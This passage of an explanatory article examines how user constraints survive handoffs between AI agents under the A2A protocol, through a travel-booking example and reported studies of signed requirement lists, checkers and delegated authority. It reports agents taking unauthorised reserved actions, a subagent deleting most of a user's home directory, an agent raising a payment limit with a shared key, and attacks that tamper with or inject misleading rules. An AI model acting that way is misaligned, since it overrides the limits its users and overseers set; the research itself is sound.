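When the system commits to a decision, that decision is unsafe if it breaks any rule in the original request and conforming if it satisfies all of them. If the system abstains, the result is neither. A separate program scores the decisions against the true rules, not against the list that the first agent wrote.

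### Fewer violations, mostly through abstention

The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With no attacker, it produced these results:

| Handoff | Conforming | Unsafe | Abstained or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| JSON | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| JSON with model checker | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Requirement list | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| Signed requirement list | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
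| Perfect signed list | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

JSON on its own made little difference. It reduced the unsafe decisions from 30 to 27 out of 48, which could easily be chance.

The requirement list cut the number of nonconforming decisions to 7, but conforming decisions rose only from 21 to 23. The other 18 tasks ended with no decision. Qwen3-8B hadn't become much better at following the rules, since 64.6 percent of its first decisions with the list still broke at least one. The code caught most of these decisions, and the merger often couldn't repair them.

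Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm doing nothing would cause. A person can usually deal with a refused payment or access request the next morning, whereas a wrong payment may be hard to recover. But if the travel agent abstains the evening before the meeting, the employee may miss the meeting, just as with the late ticket.

The researchers also added a relay model that shortened each handoff between the agents to at most 120 words while keeping its format. Unsafe decisions rose from 62.5 to 75.0 percent with free text and stayed at 56.2 percent with JSON. This is the study's best evidence that fields help without any check, though the increase with free text amounts to six tasks on one small model. The relay also damaged the structure of 16.7 percent of the unsigned requirement lists, so the receiving code rejected them.

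### Mistakes in the list

The code can enforce only what the first agent wrote down. With no attacker, Qwen3-8B's lists contained 85.1 percent of the true requirements with a correct predicate (recall), and 70.4 percent of the listed items matched a true requirement (precision).

The most common mistake was turning a preference into a binding rule, which accounted for 54 of the 139 items that passed the initial checks. This is more than the precision figure would suggest, presumably because the researchers averaged precision over lists rather than items. If the employee had said she would like a window seat and the assistant listed that as a requirement, the code would reject the good ticket whenever only aisle seats were left. A missing requirement is more dangerous, because the code has nothing to test and approves the bad ticket.

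Checking the quotations caught few of these errors. The initial checks removed only 10 of 149 items, 7 for invalid predicates and 3 for inexact quotations. A quotation can be exact even when the predicate beside it is wrong, as with the cabin rule above.

Travel requests are especially easy to mistranslate into formal rules. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, describes a request from someone who had an all-day meeting and wanted to rest the next day. The resulting rules required visits to attractions called "Meeting" and "Rest", so the planning program searched its list of attractions for places with those names. This error makes the plan fail visibly, unlike a wrong fare limit.

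Given a perfect list, Qwen3-8B made no unsafe decisions in any condition. That follows from the design, because the code then tests exactly the rules that decide the score. The rise in conforming decisions is more informative, from 43.8 percent with the signed lists that the model wrote itself to 60.4 percent with the perfect list. The system still abstained in 39.6 percent of tasks, so better extraction wouldn't have removed most of the refusals. A model this small often failed to satisfy two short rules even after the code had identified which one it had broken.

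### Code and language models as checkers

The study also compared code with a language-model checker. Both received the same signed list and proposed decision, but only the code's verdict counted. Of the 61 decisions that broke a rule while an attacker was feeding the agents false information, the code flagged 48 (78.7 percent) and the model flagged 36 (59.0 percent). The code tests every item it receives, so the 13 it missed must have come from faulty lists.

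The model's false-alarm rate was also higher than the code's, by 42.9 percentage points on 28 decisions that broke no rule. The researchers didn't try a stronger checker or a better prompt, either of which might have narrowed the gap.

Studies of other tasks found similar differences. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop software, hard-coded checks agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, and a model judge agreed on 95. The code could read the application's exact state, while the judge relied on screenshots and the record of the agent's actions. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of auditing agents for policy violations, a model judge flagged 77 percent of 207 cases, while people found violations in 20 percent. A travel agent that stopped whenever such a judge flagged a violation would often stop unnecessarily.

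The gap can nearly disappear on simpler tasks with little ambiguity. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, reports 99.87 percent agreement between its code checks and its model judge on such tasks. It also warns that carelessly written code checks are brittle.

Some rules need judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates almost for free, so using a model for this wastes time and money. But deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement, and a program that only looks for the word "conflict" would approve every disclosure that contains it. Similarly, code can compare the arrival time and the fare in the employee's request, but a search of the hotel email for the word "meeting" would miss "she is presenting to a client".

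Code also loses its advantage when another program can't reliably supply the values it checks. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) found that a deterministic checker had the best recall only where its extractor was reliable. For one chemical property, the checker caught 31 percent of the errors, while comparing repeated answers from the model caught 67 percent.

### Two models that did better with plain JSON

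The main comparison was repeated on 36 of the tasks with two other open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b. With no attacker, both did better with plain JSON than with a signed requirement list.

| Model | Handoff | Conforming | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | JSON | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Signed requirement list | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | JSON | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| gemma-4-12b | Signed requirement list | 77.8% | 16.7% |

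The difference in unsafe decisions is three tasks for each model, and the researchers didn't test it statistically. The loss of conforming decisions is larger, especially for gpt-oss-20b, which produced no usable list for 8 of the 36 tasks. In five of those, the code rejected every item. In the other three, it couldn't read the output, so part of this loss is a formatting problem that a developer could fix.

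These models rarely broke a rule with JSON, so the check had few violations to catch, while errors in the lists caused new ones. Suppose the assistant reverses the arrival predicate, requiring an arrival at minute 840 or later. The travel agent correctly chooses the 11:40 flight, but the code rejects it. In the repair round, the agent switches to the late ticket, which passes the check.

GPT-5.6-luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, showed the same pattern in an exploratory run of 12 tasks. All 12 of its decisions conformed when it was given plain JSON, but one was unsafe when it was given the signed list. The study didn't test any flagship models. If they follow plain JSON at least as reliably, checking every decision may prevent more tasks from being completed than it saves, unless the developer has reason to fear tampering.

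### What a signature adds

Software signs a list by computing a short code from the list's exact contents and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then detect a later change and refuse the list, as with an AP2 cart.

The researchers tested this by altering a rule as it passed between the agents. With Qwen3-8B, 91.7 percent of decisions were unsafe with JSON and 79.2 percent with an unsigned requirement list, because the code enforced the altered rule. With a signed list, none were unsafe, and the same was true for the two other open models. The system is designed to detect such changes, so this result was expected. It also completed no tasks correctly under this attack, because it rejected the altered lists and stopped.

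In the study's headline result, signed lists cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe decisions across three kinds of attack from 69.4 percent with JSON to 9.0 percent. One of the three is tampering, which a signature detects by definition. In the other two, an agent received false information alongside a genuine list, and the rates of unsafe decisions with signed lists (14.6 and 12.5 percent) were about the same as with no attacker. The check on the final decision kept those two rates low, and the signature contributed little.

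A signature can't correct a list that was wrong when the software signed it, just as a signed AP2 mandate can contain the wrong deadline. In a later stage, the researchers added a misleading line to the request before the first agent extracted the requirements. Unsafe decisions with signed lists rose from 14.6 to 37.5 percent for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1 to 63.9 percent for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7 to 97.2 percent for gemma-4-12b. All of those unsafe decisions involved validly signed lists that were already wrong.

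It also matters who holds the signing key. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) used A2A's Python toolkit to build a medical reimbursement system that passes requests through several agents to an insurer. They added their own signatures to each request and a separate record of what the patient's side had authorised. The system rejected 14 of 15 kinds of tampering. It failed an isolated test in which an agent widened the authority it passed on, because the code checked the order of the agents but not whether their permissions had grown.

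In another test, the hospital's agent legitimately held the shared key that protected the authorisation record. The agent raised the maximum payment from 120 to 9,000 euros, produced a new valid record and signed its request properly. The request passed all the insurer's checks. Donno and colleagues conclude that the insurer needs a way to verify the original authority, which a key shared with intermediaries can't provide.

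*Signed but Not Safe* also used a single shared key in its reported runs, though only the trusted software held it. The researchers later replayed all 832 stored checks with a separate private key for each first agent and got the same verdicts. For the trip, the employee's own software should sign the fare limit, so that neither the assistant nor the travel agent can raise it without invalidating the signature.

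### Checking the list before signing it

To catch faulty lists earlier, the researchers propose eight requirements for the step before signing and tested code for six of them. In simplified form, the code asks:

- Does every item quote the request, and do its numbers and settings match the quotation?
- Does the quotation come from the user rather than from forwarded text?
- Does it contain a word such as "must", "only" or "never"?
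- Does the list cover every sentence that contains such a word?
- If a sentence has a condition or an exception, does the predicate include every setting that the sentence names?

If any answer is no, the software refuses to sign, which is the sixth requirement. The two untested requirements are a person's confirmation before irreversible actions and a record that lets others repeat the checks.

The researchers applied these checks to their recorded runs without calling the models again. The checks blocked every unsafe decision that had followed the misleading line, and they also refused many ordinary requests:

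| Model | Ordinary requests refused | Change in conforming decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | −8.3 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | −2.8 points |
| gemma-4-12b | 22.2% | 0.0 points |

The refusals were less harmful than they look in the middle column. Of the 22 ordinary requests refused for Qwen3-8B, only 4 would have led to conforming decisions, while 7 would have led to unsafe decisions and 11 would have ended without a decision anyway.

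But the researchers call the security result a best case. They took some of the words the code looks for from the same templates that generated the attacks, and they didn't test an attacker who adapts to the checks.

The word list would also work poorly on the employee's request. Of her limits, only "she must arrive before it starts" contains a listed word; "Get approval before changing the cabin" and the sentence about the hotel don't. If the assistant left out both of those rules, the coverage check wouldn't detect the omission. If the assistant included the approval rule correctly, the code wouldn't sign the list, because the quotation has no listed word. People often state firm limits in polite or indirect language, so a developer would need either a much better test or a form where the employee marks what is binding.

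### What A2A signs and leaves unsigned

A2A has a standard place for a signature only on the Agent Card. In Google Cloud's reference, the card has a `signatures` field, but tasks, messages, parts, artifacts and statuses do not. According to Ghumare, version 0.3 added the field and version 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and check a signature, which includes first putting the card into a standard form so that harmless differences in spacing don't break the signature.

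*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that an unsigned card still conforms to the specification, which recommends that clients verify any signatures present. Even a valid signature doesn't make the card's claims true, as *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out.

Encrypted connections protect messages only while they travel between agents. If the travel agent passes the request to an airline's agent, the airline has no standard way to tell whether the fare limit is still the one the employee set. Developers can add a signed requirement list through an extension or custom metadata, and *Signed but Not Safe* suggests reusing the method A2A already has for signing cards. Every receiver would then need software that recognises and verifies the list.

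Each company would also have to decide where the check runs. In the experiment, trusted code checked each decision before it was executed. In A2A, the travel company's software makes the purchase, and the assistant can't force it to run the employee's predicates first. The assistant can run them itself, but to prevent a bad purchase it has to do so while the task waits in `INPUT_REQUIRED` for its approval. Checking the finished ticket would be too late.

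## What typed fields leave out

A program can approve a ticket that satisfies every field but that the employee would have refused. Some of these failures come from extraction errors. Others happen even when every value is correct, because the record had no field for something that mattered to her.

### Five tickets that pass every test

In each of these invented cases, the fields correctly hold the employee's limits on arrival, cabin, fare increase and what the hotel may know.

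The travel agent rebooks the employee on an outbound flight that lands at 11:40 but doesn't change her return flight, which takes off at 16:30 the same day. That return suited a morning meeting, but now she has to leave for the airport less than an hour after the meeting starts. The fields cover getting to the meeting but leave out her purpose, which was to take part in it.

Purpose also limits how an agent may use a permission. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an authorised tool call can still violate intent if the agent makes it for an unintended purpose. The travel agent is allowed to email the hotel her arrival time, but if it does so mainly to earn a commission on a room upgrade, it misuses that permission even though it follows the hotel rule.

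The fields also don't record trade-offs. Suppose one flight lands at 11:40 for 180 dollars more and another lands at 13:35 for the old fare. Both meet the constraints, so the travel agent takes the cheaper one, which then runs 40 minutes late. If the later flight had a 25 percent chance of missing the deadline and the earlier one had a 1 percent chance, the extra 180 dollars would have reduced the risk by 24 percentage points. That is worth paying if lateness would cost her more than 180 / 0.24 = 750 dollars. The record contains the fares but not the cost of being late, which she might struggle to estimate herself.

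Sometimes no flight meets every requirement. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which examines whether agents know when not to act, requires an agent in that position to identify the conflict, explain it and ask. It counts silently dropping a requirement as a failure.

Some expectations are too obvious for anyone to state. Another ticket lands at 11:40, costs 120 dollars more and keeps her in economy, but it has two connections and a seven-hour overnight wait in a terminal. She could add a limit on connections, but the next ticket might give her only 35 minutes to change airports.

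Typed fields also leave out doubt. Suppose a traveler tells her assistant that a meeting is "at two now, I think", and the assistant writes 14:00 because the field accepts only a date and time. The meeting is at 13:00, and her flight lands at 13:20. A sentence could have kept "I think", which might have prompted the travel agent to ask her to confirm the time.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context don't determine the intended actions. For example, "Rebook the Chicago trip" is underspecified if the user has more than one Chicago trip booked. Armesto and Kolb give the example "notify the customer", which could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or requesting approval. An assistant filling in an action field must choose one of these meanings, and the receiving agent can't see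 that there were others.

In the last case, the only suitable flight costs 340 dollars more. The assistant asks the employee's project manager, who agrees, and it correctly sets the approval field to true. But company policy allows only the travel desk to approve such an increase, and the desk refuses to pay. The field recorded that someone had approved the increase, but not on whose authority.

### Why a longer list still has gaps

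A developer could add a field after each of these failures. Research on contracts gives reasons to expect that the list would never be complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply that research to AI systems. Their starting point is the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have long argued that people can rarely write one, for three reasons:

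1. The parties can't foresee every circumstance that will matter.
2. Working out, writing and enforcing terms for the circumstances they do foresee can cost more than it is worth.
3. Whoever enforces the contract can't verify some conditions, even if the parties foresaw them.

Any one of these is enough to leave a gap, so the argument survives if only one of them holds.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield connect the first premise with Herbert Simon's and Oliver Williamson's work on the limits of human reasoning. Their example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The promise looks complete and would fit into typed fields, but the parties probably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

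For the second premise, they cite Steven Shavell and others on the cost of thinking through and drafting terms. Enforcement also costs money, since extra terms require more evidence and create more disputes. People may also leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. A2A's interrupted states let two agents do something similar.

The third premise covers hidden information and conditions that nobody can describe unambiguously. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trace it to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, and to Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. In the trip example, the travel agent may say that no cheaper flight was available at 10:05, and the assistant can't check that later.

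A capable language model weakens the second premise most, because it can draft a hundred travel conditions in a minute at very little cost. But the employee still has to read and confirm them, and each added condition could be wrong and block a good ticket.

The first premise is still true, but it is less damaging. A model can remind the employee to check her return flight and respond sensibly to an overnight layover that nobody foresaw, because it has learned from large amounts of text how people like to travel. But it can't infer private facts that way. If a rival firm has booked its negotiators into the hotel, even her arrival time may be sensitive, and the model can't work that out from general knowledge of travel.

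A better model does little to address the third premise. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) contrasts a ban on clicking a "Post" button, which a browser can enforce, with a ban on impersonating an administrator, which doesn't correspond to any particular button. A language model might be able to judge whether an agent broke the second ban from a full record of what it wrote, but under A2A the delegating agent often has no such record.

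People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot rewarded only for moving boxes with a person paid for the same work. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, while the person walks around it because she knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation by breaking it. They conjecture that AI systems will need a similar ability to predict what a community would consider wrong.

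Their paper is a theoretical argument about reward functions, which score an AI system's behaviour, and it predates language models that could do much of this. A modern model behind the travel company's Agent Card would probably recognise the equivalent of the vase, though a conventional booking program would not. Better understanding also doesn't remove the travel company's conflict of interest. The company may earn more from one ticket than another, so its agent could understand exactly what the employee would want and still offer her something else.

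More measurement can make this worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result by Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom on jobs where an employer can measure only some of the tasks. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so a fixed salary may suit a teacher better than payment by test scores. If the travel company trains or ranks its agent on fares and punctuality, the agent may learn to find cheap, punctual trips with miserable connections. This concerns how the company scores its agent, though, since a fare field in a single message doesn't reward anyone.

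### Is an unlisted action a permitted one?

When a task's fields don't address an action, the agent has to decide whether the action is allowed. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) distinguishes permissive closure, which allows such an action by default, from prohibitive closure, which forbids it. The paper describes permissive closure as more reasonable for simple acts such as walking or sitting, and prohibitive closure as more reasonable for sensitive acts such as sharing certain user information. The travel agent can therefore choose an aisle seat without asking, but it shouldn't send the employee's passport number to a tour operator just because no field forbids it.

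Typed fields could encourage the permissive reading. A record with slots for the cabin, the fare and the hotel looks thorough, so a receiving agent might conclude that its author had considered everything else and had no preference about it. Typed fields could also have the opposite effect, because an empty slot is easier to notice than a missing sentence. Armesto and Kolb expect typed objects to make unresolved matters visible.

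That benefit depends on what an empty value means. `"hotelMustNotKnow": []` could mean that the employee has no secrets from the hotel, or that the assistant never asked her. If the format doesn't distinguish the two, an agent reading the field can mistake missing information for permission to tell the hotel anything.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether fields have this effect. A direct test would give agents the same request in three forms: prose, typed fields, and typed fields with a warning that the list is incomplete. It would then count how often the agents took consequential actions the request didn't mention.

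The closest evidence comes from *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which gave coding agents underspecified instructions for running software systems and recorded whether they acted, asked, deferred or refused. Explicit refusals made up at most 2.5 percent of the scored runs in every configuration. Potential damage made little difference to how often agents acted. One configuration, using Claude Haiku 4.5, acted in 49.3 percent of runs at one damage level and 46.1 percent at the other. These agents plainly didn't treat an omission from their instructions as a prohibition, but the study doesn't compare typed fields with prose.

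*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident that supports the same point. A user asked a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. According to the paper, OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish and its tendency to treat an action as permitted unless someone has clearly forbidden it. This incident isn't evidence about typed fields either, but it shows how much harm an agent with broad access can do when it interprets its instructions permissively.

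### Going back to the original request

When one agent leaves a prohibition out of a handoff, the next agent sees no rule against the action. Xu and colleagues measured how often this led to unauthorised actions, and whether checking each action against the user's original request prevented them.

The benchmark has 600 office tasks in eight areas, including finance, healthcare and legal work. Each task requires some preparation and reserves certain actions for the user's approval. In one, the agents must validate pending payments to suppliers and draft a batch, but may not issue or post anything until the user approves. The agents have tools for both the preparation and the reserved actions, and no attacker interferes.

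Xu and colleagues ran the tasks with a single agent, with networks of two to eight peers, and with hierarchies in which one to three layers of supervisors divided the work. Ordinary code identified the reserved actions that took effect. These are averages over five models, with no defence in place:

| Arrangement | Tasks with all required steps completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
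| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer networks | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Hierarchies | 97.1% | 11.7% |

The agents took unauthorised actions in 2.7 percent of tasks with one layer of supervisors and in 19.8 percent with three. Deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and tool calls, so depth alone may not explain the increase. But more than 70 percent of constraint losses happened at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task.

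A strong lead agent didn't stop weaker agents from taking unauthorised actions. In the hierarchies, GPT-5.6 Sol working with copies of itself took such actions in 1.0 percent of tasks, and GPT-5.4 Nano with copies of itself in about 9.4 percent. When Sol led and Nano did the work, the rate was 24.9 percent. Sol often lost the constraint when it restated a task but usually avoided the forbidden action anyway. Nano, given the same incomplete instructions, took that action more often. An employee with an excellent assistant therefore can't assume that the travel agent it instructs will show the same restraint.

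Xu and colleagues then tested two defences. In both, a separate agent reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes one rule for every tool, so no tool goes unlisted. A rule sets the tool's permitted scope and one of three stages: authorised now, authorised after a further approval, or forbidden for this request. Before each tool call, a checker scores the scope as a match (0), uncertain (1) or a mismatch (2). It scores the three stages as 0, 1 and 2 as well, and follows the higher score:

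```
verdict = max(scope score, stage score)
0 = allow    1 = ask for confirmation    2 = deny
```

A ticket for the employee that was within scope but needed approval would score 0 on scope and 1 on approval, so the travel agent would have to ask before buying it. A ticket for a different traveller would score 2 on scope, whatever its stage.

The first defence always applies the rules made from the original request, which the system keeps outside the team of agents. In the second, each agent passes the rules to the next and may narrow but not widen them.

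| Result across six model configurations | Original rules at every call | Rules passed down the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Fewer in every configuration, but not zero | None took effect |
| Required calls blocked | At most 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
| Change in task completion | At most 4.5 points; an overall loss of 1.6 | Losses of up to 36.3 points |
| Additional tokens | 6.6–19.3% | 16.2–42.0% |

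The second defence was safe largely because it stopped the agents from working. Delegating agents couldn't predict what later steps would need, as in the first premise of the contract argument, so they narrowed the permissions too far.

In the main runs with defences, every request for confirmation was approved automatically, so the results don't show how well a person would have caught bad actions or how many requests that person would have tolerated. The tasks were synthetic, and all the agents worked inside one system with a checker they couldn't bypass. Two separate companies would not have that setup.

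The better defence still used typed rules, but it took them from the user's request rather than from the previous agent's account of it. In the trip example, the employee's own software could keep such rules and check the travel agent's proposed purchase against them. Attaching her original words to the A2A message would be easier but less reliable, because nothing would make the travel agent compare its actions with them.

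### Purposes, questions and default limits

The assistant can fill some of the gaps in advance. This invented addition to its request covers the return flight, the uncertain meeting time and actions that no other field mentions:

```json
{
  "purposeText": "She wants to take part in the whole meeting, which should last about three hours.",
  "meetingStart": {
    "value": "2026-11-12T14:00:00-06:00",
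    "confirmed": false
  },
  "ifNotListed": {
    "free_and_reversible": "go_ahead",
    "spends_money": "ask",
    "shares_personal_information": "do_not"
  }
}
```

A program can't test a ticket against the purpose text, but a language model can infer from it that a 16:30 return flight is too early. No experiment seems to have isolated how much a purpose field helps. The travel agent would still have to keep this purpose text from the hotel.

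Marking the meeting time as unconfirmed helps only if the travel agent knows what to do about it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a rule, the Look-or-Ask standard, for when an agent may act. The agent must deal with every claim that its action takes for granted before the user loses the chance to object:

```
a is licensed  ⇔  for every φ in Π(u):
    σ ⊆ φ   or   φ ∈ Q_a ∩ V_a   or   φ ∈ D_a
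```

Here `a` is the action and `Π(u)` is the set of claims. The first option is that what the agent has observed, `σ`, settles the claim, as when a full search finds only one booking to Chicago. The second is that the agent raised the question (`Q_a`) and the user decided it in favour of the action or authorised the action as it stood (`V_a`). The third, `D_a`, is disclosure while the user can still undo the action. For example, the travel agent could reserve a refundable seat and report that it had assumed a 14:00 start.

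The third option avoids interrupting the employee, but it depends on her reading the report in time. It also doesn't suit the hotel rule, because once the hotel knows the reason for her trip, the disclosure can't be undone.

Even with a good rule for when to ask questions, an agent needs a convenient way to ask them. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, one small OpenAI model asked questions roughly three times as often in OpenAI's own coding software as in OpenCode, another coding tool. The researchers conjecture that an explicit tool for asking the user explains the difference, but they didn't test its effect separately. Asking also doesn't always fix a faulty request. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, a benchmark that gives agents flawed user input, the benefit of clarification varied with the type of fault and the simulated user's personality.

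Default limits cover actions that neither side thought to ask about. Xu and colleagues' system writes one rule per tool, but the assistant can't do that because it can't see the travel agent's tools. It can instead set defaults by effect, as the `ifNotListed` field does. The categories need care, because cancelling the employee's old seat costs nothing at the time, but she may not be able to get it back. If the defaults are too strict, though, the travel agent will stop for every baggage fee.

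### Who may delegate what

Proving who sent a request doesn't settle what the sender may authorise. In the project manager's case, a signature can prove that the message came from the assistant, but not that the manager was allowed to approve 340 dollars or that the assistant was allowed to act on his approval. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?* argues that companies using MCP and A2A are solving the problem of connecting agents faster than the problem of authority.

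Somebody has to trace authority back to its source. The usual rule is that a receiving agent's permissions must not exceed those of the sender:

```
travel agent's authority ⊆ assistant's authority ⊆ employee's authority
```

In Xu and colleagues' version, delegation may copy or narrow the authority a user has granted, but it may not create authority, widen it or activate it early. They add that neither agreement among agents nor completion of earlier steps counts as authorisation. If the assistant and the travel agent both think the 340-dollar increase is sensible, they still need approval from someone entitled to give it.

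The rule covers what the travel agent does on the employee's behalf, not everything it can do. The agent can issue tickets in the airline's system, which neither she nor her assistant can do directly. This wider access creates a risk. If a colleague's assistant asks for her itinerary, the travel agent could open it even though the colleague has no right to see it. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own access on behalf of a requester who lacks that right.

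*SudoBench* has 135 pairs of scenarios in which the prompt is identical but the authorisation differs, so an agent should comply in one case and refuse in the other. It passes only if it gets both right. Better wording or more precise fields in the prompt couldn't distinguish the two cases. The agent needs reliable information about the requester's permissions, which *SudoBench* reports that current agent software doesn't supply.

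Narrowing permissions at every step doesn't cover every constraint either. Armesto and Kolb describe an institution that lets a user draft a payment instruction or approve a payment, but not both in the same workflow. Similarly, the employee's assistant may request a fare exception and pass on other people's approvals, but it shouldn't approve its own request.

An agent can also execute something different from what a person with the right authority meant to authorise. *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the authorization-execution gap. The travel desk might approve a 340-dollar increase believing the ticket is refundable, and the travel agent might buy one that isn't.

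A message could include fields for the approver, the amount, the exact ticket and whether the recipient may delegate further. With those fields, the travel agent would know what to verify, but it would still need to check the company's travel policy or ask the travel desk whether a project manager may approve 340 dollars.
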